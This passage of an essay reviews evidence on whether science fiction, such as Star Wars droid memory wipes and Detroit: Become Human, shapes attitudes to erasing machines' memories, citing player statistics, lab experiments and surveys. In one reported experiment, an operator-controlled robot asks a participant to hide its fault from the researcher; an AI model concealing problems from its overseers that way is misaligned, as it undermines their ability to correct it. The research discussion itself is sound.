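Last says it took him three decades to see that droids are slaves, though he had watched the first film dozens of times as a child. He remembers hating the Jawas without knowing why, and being glad when they died. He now believes he had half recognised them as slave traders. If he is right, the films didn't completely hide the droids' slavery from him. It's hard to know how far to trust this, since he is explaining a childhood feeling with a theory he formed as an adult. The essay is also partly a provocation, in which he defends the Empire's destruction of a planet.

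Sofge opens his 2013 Slate article, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, by declaring that "George Lucas doesn't care about metal people." He contrasts the droids with the enslaved elves in Harry Potter, where Hermione objects to their treatment and, in Somin's summary, most readers side with her. The comparison suggests that one character's protest can change how an audience sees a whole practice, but Somin points out that the elves also look more human than R2-D2, which may also explain readers' sympathy.

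Essays like these get published because they tell readers something they supposedly missed, so critics have a reason to understate how many viewers already pity droids like C-3PO. None of them counted those viewers. The Looper critic says casual fans rarely discuss the treatment of droids, which may well be true, but people can feel sorry for a character without discussing it online. Swanson and Schwitzgebel think most of us squirm when a droid is in danger because we tacitly assume it has a life to lose. The first commenter on their post disagrees and says we simply enjoy droids as characters.

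Last and Sofge show that a person can watch these films many times and end up indignant on the droids' behalf. Their essays would refute the training claim if it meant that the films always teach acceptance. They do little to undermine it as a claim about audiences on average, because someone who had learned to accept memory wipes would have no reason to write an essay on the subject.

In *Knights of the Old Republic EP20*, Young (2015) discusses a Star Wars game in which the players had to decide what to do about a runaway robot that someone owned. He writes that the films don't present droids as an oppressed class, and that he gives Lucas the benefit of the doubt about slavery. To reconcile these views, he had always assumed that droids don't really have feelings, and he admits that he made this up himself.

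Young infers what droids must be like inside from the fact that decent people own them. Sabriel thinks the characters reason the same way. They see everyone wiping droids and conclude that nobody need care about them, or as he puts it, "Monkey see, monkey believe." This is close to the training claim, but applied to people inside the story. Young's version offers a plausible way for the belief to reach the audience, through trust in the heroes and the film-maker. But the belief may not extend beyond the fiction, since Young adopted it to make sense of Star Wars and says nothing about applying it to a machine in his own house.

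## What players of Detroit: Become Human did and thought

*Detroit: Become Human* records what its players do, whereas critics of Star Wars have mostly had to guess how audiences feel about droids. The flowchart at the end of each chapter can show the percentage of players worldwide who took each path, counting only those who connected to the PlayStation network. Psychologists have analysed these percentages, watched people play in a laboratory, and tested whether playing as Kara for half an hour changes what people believe about machines. The experimenters never asked who may erase a machine's memory, so their findings are only indirect evidence about the training claim.

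### What the flowcharts count

Elisabeth Holl and André Melzer, of the University of Luxembourg, used the worldwide percentages to study how players make moral choices. While the work was under way, Holl (2019) explained in *Rise of the machines* that she had to play every possible outcome at least once to see all the percentages. The game has 32 chapters, and some of their branches open only if the player took the required action much earlier.

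Holl planned to have three trained coders independently pick out the decisions that test a player's sense of right and wrong. The coders would also note which android the player was controlling, whether the other characters were humans or androids, and whether the decision had a time limit.

*Moral Minds in Gaming* (Holl and Melzer, 2021) classed 73.21% of the game's decisions as morally relevant, most of them concerning harm or authority. Players tended to choose the good option, especially under time pressure and when nonhuman characters were involved.

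The finding that players treated androids better than humans may be only weak evidence against the training claim. Players who had absorbed the idea that androids are property would probably treat them worse than humans, but the scenes differ in more than whether the characters are human. In Kara's story, the androids are mostly characters who need help, such as Alice and the prisoners in Zlatko's basement, while the humans include Todd and Zlatko. A player who shoots Todd to protect Alice hasn't shown a low opinion of humans in general. The player also always controls an android, so kindness to other androids may be loyalty to their own side.

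The percentages can also mislead in simpler ways. In the opening chapter, Connor can find a fish floundering beside a broken aquarium. Holl reports that by 10 August 2018, 64% of players had saved it and 6% had looked at it and left it there. The other 30% never examined it, and many of them may not have noticed it. Of the players who did examine the fish, more than nine in ten saved it.

A percentage for Kara's second reset would be even harder to interpret, because some players leave her reset when they run out of time and others do so to complete the flowchart. Neither reason shows whether they think Zlatko was entitled to erase her.

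Holl acknowledged that she didn't know how many players the percentages represented or how the game counted people who replayed a chapter. The figures also don't show players' motives. She suspected that a game like this attracts a particular kind of player. The sample is unlikely to be too small, since 1.5 million people had played the game for a total of 20 million hours within ten weeks of its release.

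Moini, in the student essay *Morality, AI, and Humanity in Detroit*, argues that the game encourages players to make whatever choice they think is most moral. Bubnowska (2025), in *How decisive are you while playing a video game?*, goes further and examines the "illusion of choice" in the game. If both are right, the high share of good choices partly reflects how well the game's writers steered players towards them.

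### Playing Connor in a laboratory

A laboratory gives researchers more control over who plays and how often. *To Kill or Not to Kill* (Holl, Steffgen and Melzer, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 101 people played four chapters, which took about 55 minutes and included up to 13 moral decisions. *Kill or Spare* describes the same experiment, as does a poster by Holl and Melzer, also titled *To Kill or Not to Kill*, which gives more of the numbers. The three therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence.

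The participants were 65 women and 36 men with an average age of 23. They played video games for about four hours a week on average. After a training chapter, they played "The Hostage", "The Interrogation" and "Meet Kamski". They played as Connor in all three, and nobody played as Kara.

Before starting, 39 participants read a character sheet meant to make them take the character's moral side seriously, 42 read one meant to loosen their moral restraint, and the remaining 20 read neither. The researchers expected the sheets to influence how people played, but the three groups made moral choices at almost the same rate (69.88%, 69.71% and 67.50%). Significantly more players chose the moral option in eight of the 13 decisions and the immoral option in two. The other three decisions showed no significant difference.

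Participants chose the moral option in 72.08% of timed decisions and 65.50% of untimed ones. This difference doesn't show that people's first reaction is kindness and that they talk themselves out of it when they have time, because the timed and untimed decisions were not the same decisions. Holl and Melzer call this part of the design quasi-experimental for that reason.

The character sheets' lack of effect matters more for the training claim. People who had just read a text encouraging them to be ruthless played no more ruthlessly than anyone else, which suggests that they brought their own morals to the game. That fits Somin's suspicion that audiences already have an attitude to droids when they arrive. The evidence is modest, though, because a page of instructions is a much weaker influence than years of films.

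Laboratory players faced one choice about an android's memory in "The Interrogation", where Connor, a detective, can probe a suspect's memory for evidence. That choice differs from an owner's decision to order a wipe, which is meant to get rid of evidence.

Players' choices in a game, even perfectly measured, are not the same as their attitudes outside it. A player can leave Kara reset out of curiosity and feel awful about it. Another can rescue her and then delete a chatbot's history without hesitation, which is consistent if he thinks Kara is someone and the chatbot isn't. *Moral Decision-Making in Video Games* (Holl, 2022) summarises focus groups in which frequent players said they deliberately choose between light entertainment and something more meaningful, depending on their mood. Holl's laboratory study also looked for links between players' choices and their general empathy, without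 a clear result, though one might expect such a link if choices in the game were a good guide to character.

### What players told Chloe

Chloe, the android who hosts *Detroit*'s main menu, also asks players for their opinions in a questionnaire and then shows the worldwide results as percentages. Quantic Dream's *How Chloe Became Human* (2021) mentions millions of answers. The answers are anonymous, and the studio knows only which country each person is playing in.

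Journalists copied down some of the results in 2018, when the game was new.

| Chloe's question | Yes | No | Don't know | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you let an android look after your children? | 50% | 22% | 28% | CGMagazine, early access |
| Would you let a machine operate on you in an emergency? | 79% | 8% | not given | CGMagazine, early access |
| The same question about surgery | 73% | 11% | 16% | GamingPH, June |
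| Could machines develop consciousness one day? | 71% | 13% | 16% | GamingPH, June |

The early figures come from CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future*, whose writer answered the questions while reviewing the game, and the later ones from GamingPH's *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* (2018). COGconnected's *Detroit* (2018) adds that 67% would consider a relationship with an android that looks human. In the early results, 79% also thought that machines would one day threaten humanity. The same percentage said yes to robot surgery, so many of the people who feared machines must also have been willing to let one operate on them.

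About seven in ten respondents think a machine could become conscious, which makes it hard to argue that *Detroit*'s players see machines as mere appliances. The survey doesn't show whether the game influenced this view. COGconnected describes Chloe asking people to take part when they log in, when some would barely have started the story, and people who buy a game about conscious androids may well have liked the idea beforehand. The answers are also little evidence of what players think about ownership, since parents who would trust an android with their children might think of it as a family member or as a very good appliance.

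Chloe's own situation raises the question of ownership more directly than any question she asks. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the game in effect gives the player a Chloe at the start. Once the player has finished the story for the first time, she asks for her freedom. If the player agrees, she leaves for good and the menu stays empty. The player is her owner, whereas everywhere else in the game they control an android that somebody else owns or used to own. By letting her go, the player loses at least her company.

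Some players evidently missed Chloe. Guillaume de Fondaumière, one of the studio's two chief executives, polled players on Twitter about getting a new Chloe, and the studio promised an update. In the Daily Dot article *‘Detroit*, Baker-Whitelaw was scathing about this, joking that an anti-slavery game would now make sure fans could keep a slave. The joke is fair, but wanting Chloe back doesn't prove that someone thinks of androids as property. A menu with a friendly face is nicer than an empty room, and the players who had freed Chloe had done what she asked.

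Other researchers have questioned players outside the game. *Individualized Communal Experience* (2023) used an online survey to study what immerses people in *Detroit* and what guides their choices. For a bachelor's thesis from Latvia, *Spēlētāju viedoklis par cilvēka-androīda komunikāciju videospēlē “Detroit”*, Grīnberga (2023) recruited players through Facebook and Reddit communities and asked for their opinions on how humans and androids communicate in the game. Members of these communities are likely to be enthusiasts, and neither survey could compare players with similar people who had never played.

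### Thirty-five students and Chloe's questions

A team from Germany, Ireland and Britain ran two experiments centered on Kara to test whether the game changes players' beliefs. They measured beliefs before and after play and compared groups who played different things. Their manuscript was still under review in 2025.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 35 students, aged 18 to 50, at an art, design and technology institute in Dún Laoghaire, Ireland. Only four had played *Detroit* before. The researchers randomly divided the students into an experimental group of 18 and a control group of 17. Everyone played two chapters as Kara, which took 15 to 35 minutes. Both groups saw her look after a child, but only the experimental group played a chapter in which she confronts the question of whether she is conscious.

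The control group therefore also played *Detroit* as an android, so comparing the groups tests what one chapter adds, not how half an hour of the game compares with doing something else.

The students answered five of Chloe's questions on paper before and after playing. The researchers scored "yes" as 2, "don't know" as 1 and "no" as 0, but reversed the scoring for the question about technology threatening mankind. The students also rated how strongly they felt for their character on a five-point scale, and the experimental group scored higher, 3.74 against 3.05.

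Across all 35 students, willingness to let an android look after their children rose from 0.54 to 1.11, and belief that machines could become conscious rose from 1.06 to 1.29. Their answers about relationships with androids, the threat from technology and emergency surgery didn't change significantly. Most had been happy from the start to let a machine operate on them, which left little room for the game to increase their trust.

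The rise for childcare was large for half an hour's play and similar in both groups (0.53 in the control group and 0.61 in the experimental group). Kara spends much of her time being patient with a frightened child, so it makes sense that people who had just played her warmed to android nannies. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped for, since they answered the same five questions twice in one sitting. The study had no group that didn't play, so nobody can separate these explanations.

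The researchers gave more weight to the question about consciousness. The increase was statistically significant in the experimental group but not in the control group, and they inferred that the chapter about Kara's awakening had caused it. Their averages don't support this. The experimental group's average rose from 1.00 to 1.22, a total of four points across 18 people. The whole sample gained eight points, so the 17 people in the control group must have gained the other four, which is a slightly larger average rise.

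The significance tests gave different results for the two groups because the changes were distributed differently. In the experimental group, four people moved up one step and nobody moved down. The changes in the control group were less even, with at least one student jumping from "no" to "yes", and uneven changes give a less significant result for the same average. So the experiment gives some reason to think that playing as Kara makes people a little more open to machine consciousness, but no reason to think that the chapter on that subject is responsible.

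The students also scored lower than the people who had answered Chloe's survey. Scored the same way, the early childcare results averaged 1.28 for her respondents, more than twice the students' starting score. On consciousness, her respondents averaged 1.58 and the students 1.06. *Detroit*'s own audience either started out friendlier to androids or became so by playing for much longer, and it's impossible to tell which from surveys of that audience.

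### Fifty students and an android in virtual reality

The second experiment, at Edge Hill University in England, had 50 volunteers with an average age of 21. Everyone played 15 minutes of "A New Home", in which Kara does Todd's housework. Half then played ten minutes of "Stormy Night", in which she rescues Alice from Todd. The other half, the control group, played "Fugitives", in which Kara and Alice look for somewhere to spend the night.

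This time the researchers put the volunteers with more experience of *Detroit* in the experimental group instead of assigning people at random. That is a serious flaw, because someone who has already chosen to play this game for hours probably likes Kara, and perhaps androids in general, more than someone who hasn't. Any difference between the groups could have existed before the experiment, and the researchers took no earlier measurements that could rule this out.

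After playing, the volunteers rated their attachment to Kara and their views on androids. They then put on a virtual reality headset and met a rather mechanical-looking android, which asked them personal questions and let them choose how close to stand. They decided how much of an imaginary £100 to let it invest. Finally, they judged moral dilemmas, including one about a shipwreck in which a man pushes an android back into the water and it drowns.

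The experimental group felt closer to Kara and said they would be more upset if she died. They were also more open to androids as companions at home and as romantic or sexual partners. But they were no more willing to give androids autonomy, and they didn't hand over significantly more money, stand significantly closer or copy the android's gestures more.

In the shipwreck scenario, the experimental group was more likely to call it a crime when an android pushed a drowning man into the water. When the man drowned the android, the two groups were about equally likely to call it a crime, and they didn't differ significantly on whether it was murder. The experimental group was thus stricter about what androids owe humans, but not about what humans owe androids, a combination an owner could easily accept. One would expect the opposite pattern if rescuing Alice as Kara had persuaded people that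 androids' lives count.

Any single result here could be due to chance, though, because the team made more than thirty comparisons. At the usual threshold, one or two would come out significant even if the chapters had no effect. Some of the reported statistics are also plainly misprints, such as a probability of 1.55. Several tests counted only differences in the direction the researchers had predicted, which makes it easier to get a significant result. The experimental group also spoke faster and paused more often during the virtual reality session. The researchers took this as a sign of deeper thought, but it could equally have been a sign of nerves.

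### How large an effect these studies could find

A failure to find a difference means little if the study was too small to find one. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

$$d_{\min} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Psychologists conventionally call a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For a single group measured before and after, the square root becomes $\sqrt{1/n}$, and the standard deviation measures how much the individual changes vary.

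| Comparison | People | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| First Kara experiment, before and after | 35 | 0.47 |
| First Kara experiment, between groups | 18 and 17 | 0.95 |
| Second Kara experiment, between groups | 25 and 25 | 0.79 |
| Connor experiment, between the two character sheets | 39 and 42 | 0.62 |

These figures are approximate, and exact calculations for such small groups give slightly worse ones. In the first Kara experiment, a second chapter would have had to raise support for android childcare by about three-quarters of a point more than the control chapter did, on a scale from 0 to 2. The actual gap was 0.08. In the laboratory study with Connor, the two character sheets would have had to shift players' moral choices by about ten percentage points.

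The Kara experiments could therefore detect only large differences between groups, and a film or game rarely has a large effect on what people believe. A good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 390 people in each group. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 25 people per group, a difference had to be about 0.5 or more to count as significant even on the more lenient tests, so a true effect of 0.2 could have reached significance only if it was measured at more than twice its real size.

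In the second experiment, volunteers answered the question closest to the training claim by rating how androids should be treated, on a scale from tools through pets to humans. The groups' answers didn't differ significantly. The estimated effect of the experimental chapter was 0.17 towards better treatment, but with 50 people the plausible range is about −0.4 to 0.7, so the chapter could have made people moderately less considerate towards androids or much more considerate.

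Even with a larger sample, this experiment would be a poor test of the training claim, because everyone played "A New Home". Both groups spent 15 minutes as Kara, an android fresh from a reset, so comparing them can't show how the reset affected players' views. The researchers asked about housework, nursing, romance and murder, but not whether Todd was entitled to have Kara's memory wiped.

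## Whether science fiction changes attitudes to real machines

The Kara experiments tested one game on a few dozen people. Psychologists have studied the wider question of whether fiction can change what people think about the real world for much longer. Their research suggests that a film or game could teach a norm through repetition, or by absorbing people so deeply that they stop arguing with it.

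### Repetition and absorption

George Gerbner, an American communications researcher, developed cultivation theory from the late 1960s onwards to explain the effects of television. He thought no single programme changes a viewer much, but years of similar programmes shape people's idea of what the world is like. His best-known example is crime. American television showed far more violence than most viewers would ever meet, and people who watched a lot of television tended to overestimate their own danger. Viewers saw the same pattern so often that it came to seem normal, without anyone having to tell them the streets were unsafe.

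Most of the evidence for cultivation comes from surveys, and the correlations are usually weak. Heavy viewers also differ from light viewers in other ways. If they live in rougher neighbourhoods, for example, they may have good reason to be afraid. Gerbner's example is about viewers' estimates of how common something is, and a viewer who believes that everyone wipes droids may still think it's wrong.

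Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that readers absorbed in a story, an experience they called "transportation", have little attention left for disputing what it takes for granted. This could explain how a single story has an effect. Researchers now measure transportation with statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally". In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues distinguish absorption in a story from involvement with one of its characters. The distinction matters for memory wipes because a viewer absorbed in the end of *Revenge of the Sith* could share R2-D2's amusement or C-3PO's fright.

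People don't carry everything in a story over to real life. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by Rapp and others, who gave readers the same information in either an ordinary or a fantastic story. Readers used that information to answer questions about the real world in both cases, but less often when the story was fantastic.

### What this predicts for C-3PO and Kara

Organa's order to wipe C-3PO's memory takes a few seconds, so someone who has watched *Revenge of the Sith* ten times has seen perhaps a minute or two of it. The films show ownership far more often, through droids who are sold, wear restraining bolts and call people "master". If cultivation theory is right, people who watch a lot of Star Wars should find it natural that machines have owners. Any effect on their view of memory wipes should be weaker and appear mainly in fans who also follow the series, comics and games,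 where wipes are common.

Absorption makes the joke more likely to work. A viewer laughing with R2-D2 is unlikely to ask whether the order is fair. But rewatching the film may weaken the effect, because a viewer who knows the plot has time to notice other things. Last, who saw the first film dozens of times as a child, eventually decided that the droids were slaves.

For *Detroit*, cultivation predicts very little. Holl's figures for the first ten weeks work out at about 13 hours per player, which is a long time for one story but far less than years of television viewing. Absorption predicts a larger effect, in the opposite direction to the training claim. The player has to resist Kara's second reset and recover her memories, which the chapter treats as worth recovering.

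*Detroit* also takes place in a real city in 2038, while Star Wars is set in a distant galaxy. Appel and colleagues expect near-future stories to most influence how people understand technology they may live with, and Rapp's result supports this. Star Wars could therefore make its audience slightly more comfortable with owning machines, while *Detroit* could make its players less comfortable with wiping them.

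### Robots in a story and robots in a room

Experiments have tested whether fiction changes how people respond to real robots, but not whether it changes what people think owners may do to their robots. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, had 75 people meet a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Beforehand, some read a short story, some read a factual leaflet about the robot, and some read nothing. Those who read the story found Telenoid less eerie than the other two groups did, and they also found it more human.

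Zhu (2015), summarising the study on a blog about the psychology of fiction, suggests that stories can help people overcome the "uncanny valley", the unease that many feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. That would help anyone selling androids. It could also benefit the androids, since people may find it easier to pity a machine that seems more human. But people can be comfortable around a machine, even fond of it, and still regard it as their property.

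Appel and colleagues also used a film instead of a short story. They randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012) or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about a would-be inventor of a time machine and has no robots. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the care robot that his son has bought him. The researchers analysed the answers of 56 students, 29 of whom had seen the robot film. The two films were about equally absorbing, scoring 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7.

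Students who saw *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what care robots could do, by a full point on a five-point scale. They weren't noticeably more willing to use one (a difference of 0.16 points, with a plausible range of about −0.3 to 0.65). Both results were almost the same two weeks later. A film can therefore give people a clearer idea of a technology without much changing their willingness to use it, though a study this small could have missed a modest change.

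The researchers put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their own principles, and students who felt that were more willing to use them. Multiplying the estimates for the three links gives the size of the whole path:

$$1.00 \times 0.38 \times 0.79 \approx 0.30$$

This path was statistically significant, but only its first link was tested by random assignment. The other two are correlations between the students' own answers. A student who already liked robots would probably have said both that they fitted her principles and that she could imagine using one, whichever film she saw. The path (0.30) is a reasonable guess at how the film might work, but it isn't good evidence that the film made anyone more willing to use a robot.

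*Robot & Frank* has a memory wipe near the end. The robot has helped Frank with his burglaries, so its memory could send him to prison. Frank hesitates to erase it, and the robot persuades him by arguing that it isn't a real person and exists only to help him. Like Todd, Frank gets rid of evidence, but the scene is more like C-3PO's goodbye in Babu Frik's workshop.

Twenty-nine students watched a film in which an owner reluctantly wipes a machine he has grown fond of, and then filled in a questionnaire about robots. None of the questions was about memory, and even if one had been, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the wipe from that of the rest of the film.

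### What science fiction fans think

In one survey, science fiction fans cared more than other people about how AIs are treated. If the genre generally taught people to see machines as property, fans should have cared less. For *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) questioned 300 Americans online and analysed 283 of the responses. They measured how strongly people identified as fans with four statements, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", each rated from 1 to 7.

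Stronger fans expected future AIs to have more of a mind, and were less inclined to say that fairness doesn't apply to AIs. Each extra point of fan identity was associated with a rating about 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale of mind in future AIs, and 0.38 points lower on a seven-point scale of excluding AIs from fairness. The predicted differences between the weakest and strongest fans are about 26 points and 2.3 points. The standardised coefficients were 0.30 and −0.36, among the strongest in the survey.

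Science fiction fans' extra concern seems to be mostly about AIs. People in the survey also placed 12 beings and things, including a refugee, a chicken, an apple tree and a robot, inside or outside their circle of moral concern. Fan identity didn't significantly predict how wide that circle was, which gives some reason to doubt that fans are simply generous towards everyone.

That still doesn't show that the stories caused it. People who already suspect that machines could have feelings may be more likely to enjoy robot stories and become fans. Belief that technology has something like a spirit also strongly predicted concern for AIs in the same survey. Pauketat and Anthis added this belief to their analysis after fan identity, so the figures for fans don't adjust for it. They suggest narrative persuasion as one possible explanation and leave it for others to test.

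Someone can also be a fan of science fiction without having seen much of it, let alone many memory wipes. A *Star Trek* fan, for example, may never have seen Organa order C-3PO's memory wiped. Pauketat and Anthis asked how often people saw or read about robots and AI, but they averaged the answers with how often people used such devices, so there is no separate figure for seeing or reading about them.

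The result counts against a strong version of the training claim, in which science fiction makes its keenest audience indifferent to machines. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which robot stories attract unusually sympathetic people and then make them slightly less sympathetic. None of the published questions mentions erasure, so the result also can't rule out that a fan could believe an AI deserves fair treatment but think of clearing its memory as something like a software update.

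The result also may not apply to chatbots. On average, people rated future AIs 55 out of 100 for having a mind, and the AIs of 2021 only 36. They also valued the feelings of future AIs more. Fans may sympathize with the androids they expect to meet one day without sympathizing with the chatbot on their phone.

### Science fiction in the case for robot rights

Scholars who write about AI rights have often drawn on the same kind of fiction. For *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched the full texts of 270 academic works on the subject and found the phrase "science fiction" in 101 of them (37.4%).

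| Search term | Works containing it, out of 270 |
|---|---|
| Asimov | 71 |
| Frankenstein | 30 |
| "Star Trek" | 23 |
| R.U.R. | 19 |
| "Star Wars" | 16 |

Harris and Anthis (2021) found the works for an earlier review, *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, by searching academic databases for phrases such as "robot rights". Harris didn't check the keyword matches by hand, so some may be only titles in reference lists. A mention also doesn't mean that the writer argues for robot rights, since an opponent can cite Isaac Asimov too.

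Some scholars reason with examples from science fiction, though they don't take their conclusions from it. *Science Fiction as a Guide for AI, Personhood, and Moral Consideration* takes its cases from Asimov and the television series *Black Mirror*. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam began a discussion of robot consciousness by noting that robots in science fiction can have feelings and character, and in the same paper he raised the possibility of "civil rights of robots".

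*Star Wars* ranks low. More of the works mention *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play of the early 1920s, though far more people have seen *Star Wars*. In the play, a Humanity League demands better treatment for robot workers, and the robots later revolt. Harris notes that *R.U.R.* explicitly addresses how robots should be treated, whereas *Star Wars* usually serves only as a familiar reference. Perhaps a story helps the case for robot rights mainly when a character argues for them. Sofge suggested much the same in the comparison with Hermione and the elves in *Harry Potter*. If so, Organa's scene is unlikely to turn many viewers into campaigners for droids, because nobody speaks up for the frightened C-3PO.

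### What a description of an AI's feelings can do

The best recent causal evidence comes from much plainer stories. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, who read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and looks things up.

In one experiment, 256 people read about a machine called Corion. One group read that Corion could feel, and that it took intense pleasure in a cool breeze and stayed content long afterwards. The other group read that it couldn't feel and didn't notice the breeze. Both groups then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. They rated Corion's capacity to feel, and then answered questions about robots and AIs in general.

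People who had read about a Corion that could feel rated it 69 out of 100 for feeling, while the other group rated it 6. The description had a far smaller effect on how people thought AIs in general should be treated. Those who had read about the feeling Corion were more inclined to say that fairness applies to AIs, by 0.26 standard deviations. On a broader measure, which included whether it's wrong to damage a robot without its consent, the difference was 0.24 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

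Another experiment, with 254 people, described Corion either as independent or as unable to act on its own. Independence raised moral consideration by 0.33 and 0.44 on the same two measures. Across all four experiments, though, the ability to feel mattered more.

People carried attitudes from one imaginary machine over to AIs in general, which supports the last step of the training claim, the one that looked hardest. But the change was mostly in the machines' favour, and even a direct statement about an AI's feelings had only a small effect. A few seconds of film would probably have less.

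The feeling Corion also increased people's perception of AI as harmful by 0.32 of a standard deviation and their support for bans on advanced AI by 0.30. Sympathy and fear can evidently rise together, so a scene that persuades viewers that a droid has a mind might make some of them more supportive of wiping it. Sabriel gave roughly this reason on Slashdot, arguing that a droid with a mind of its own might turn on its owner.

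### An experiment on wipe scenes

Nobody seems to have tested whether watching a routine wipe changes what people think an owner may do to a real machine, though a direct test wouldn't be very difficult. The studies so far compare a robot story with a leaflet, a film without robots, or a different description. The Kara experiments come closest in subject, but everyone in them played as an android that had just been reset.

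An experiment to test whether such scenes change attitudes to real machines would need a short film made for the purpose, because most people already have opinions about characters like C-3PO. The film would introduce a household robot and its owner, then end in one of three ways. In the routine version, the owner asks a technician to clean the robot, charge it and wipe its memory, and somebody chuckles when it protests. In the mourned version, the owner gives the same order for the same reason, but a friend of the robot objects and says goodbye to it. In the unrelated version, the technician repairs a wheel instead. All three versions should include the robot so that researchers can separate the effect of the wipe from the effect of meeting a likeable machine.

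The researchers would assign people to the versions at random and ask their questions only afterwards, in what looks like a separate survey. They could adapt an item that Pauketat and colleagues used, so that it concerns erasing a robot's memory without its consent instead of damaging its body. They should also ask whether someone who buys a second-hand home robot may erase what it remembers of the previous family, and whether the manufacturer may do so without asking the customer. A person may want the right to delete a chatbot's records only because they contain his secrets, so some of the cases should involve memories that contain nobody's secrets.

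If the training claim is right, viewers should support erasure more after the routine wipe than after the wheel repair. If the sympathy explanation is right, they should support it less. The mourned version would show whether staging matters. If it reduced support for erasure and the routine version changed nothing, then a wipe affects viewers' attitudes when the story presents it as a loss but not when it presents it as a chore.

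Since describing an AI's feelings outright moved people by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the experiment should be able to detect an effect of 0.2 or so. Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest detectable effect gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

| Effect to detect ($d$) | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
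| 0.5 | 63 | 189 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 753 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 4,704 |

On the seven-point fairness scale that Pauketat and Anthis used, an effect of 0.2 would be about a third of a point. About 7% of people in the Corion experiments with 254 and 256 participants failed an attention check, so researchers would need to recruit nearly 1,270 people to allow for a similar failure rate. That would be a large study for this field, but less than half the combined size of the four Corion experiments.

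A study of that size would also be informative if it found no difference. The margin of error would be about 0.14 standard deviations either way, so an estimate close to zero would rule out anything more than a very small effect from a single viewing.

It wouldn't rule out cultivation, which happens over years of exposure. A longer version could show people a different routine wipe every week for a couple of months and question them some time after the last one. For *Detroit*, researchers could have half the participants play through Kara's reset at Zlatko's while the others watch a recording, to see whether controlling the victim makes a difference. Finding enough people would be harder, though. Appel and colleagues planned for only 25 per group, partly because each session took two hours.

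## How people react when a real machine's memory is erased

A laboratory in Canada staged something close to Organa's order with a real robot. In *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* (2015), Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues had each participant sit alone with a NAO, a plastic humanoid robot 57 centimetres tall, and solve a Sudoku puzzle with it. The robot made small talk about the weather and the participant's studies. A hidden operator controlled it, but the participants believed it was acting by itself.

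After five minutes the robot began to twitch, stutter and talk nonsense. It eventually said that it had a virus and was afraid repairs would erase its memory, and it asked the participant not to tell the researcher. The researcher came in anyway, acting as if this were a boring, routine chore, and pressed a pretend button on the robot's head. About ten seconds later the robot introduced itself in a new voice and asked for the participant's name.

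During the reset, the researcher gave participants a questionnaire on which they rated how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "sympathetic", "upset" and "warm", from 1 to 5, for a total between 24 and 120. Other participants went through the same scenario with an animated NAO, either on an ordinary screen or added to live video of the table in front of them. A comparison group played Sudoku with a physical robot that worked properly until the researcher ended the session.

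| What participants met | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robot, no fault and no reset | 12 | 55 |
| Physical robot, reset | 12 | 66 |
| Animated robot in live video, reset | 13 | 56 |
| Animated robot on a screen, reset | 14 | 55 |

People who watched the physical robot's reset felt more sympathy for it than people who had only played Sudoku, so the researcher's casual manner didn't prevent sympathy. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and a score of 66 averages 2.75 per emotion, slightly below the middle of the scale. The comparison group also didn't see the virus or the pleading, so the sympathy may have begun before the reset. Measuring the effect of the researcher's bored manner would have required a second version in which someone was sorry to reset the robot.

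The published averages, spread and group size for the physical robot are identical in the two comparisons, so the same 12 people apparently were in both. If they were unusually soft-hearted, both results are exaggerated.

The animated robots' resets aroused no more feeling than a Sudoku game with no reset. This may not explain why cinema audiences can laugh at C-3PO, since a film has music, actors and two hours in which to make people care. Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?* compares the scenario to a "common movie cliché" in which somebody unpopular harms the hero's friend. Seo and colleagues also had a professional artist help them write it. They used a film technique to make people feel sorry for a machine, which counts somewhat against the idea that films mainly discourage such sympathy.

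A later experiment, *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023), used the same kind of scene to test whether sympathy leads people to credit a robot with feelings. Its robot, a NAO, tells the participant, "I don't want to lose all my memories." This line makes the test hard to interpret, because a participant who later says the robot can feel fear may only be repeating what it told them.

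### Which machines people hesitate to harm

Seo's participants only watched, but in a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and others, participants had to switch the robot off themselves, having heard that this would erase its memory and personality. They hesitated longer if the robot had been agreeable, according to a review of earlier work in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024).

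Ladak and colleagues then used a conjoint experiment to compare 11 features that might make people care about an AI. Each of 1,163 Americans saw 13 pairs of imaginary "artificial beings" whose features varied at random, and picked the one they thought it would be more morally wrong to harm. The random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature raised a being's chance of being picked.

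| Feature, at its highest level | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
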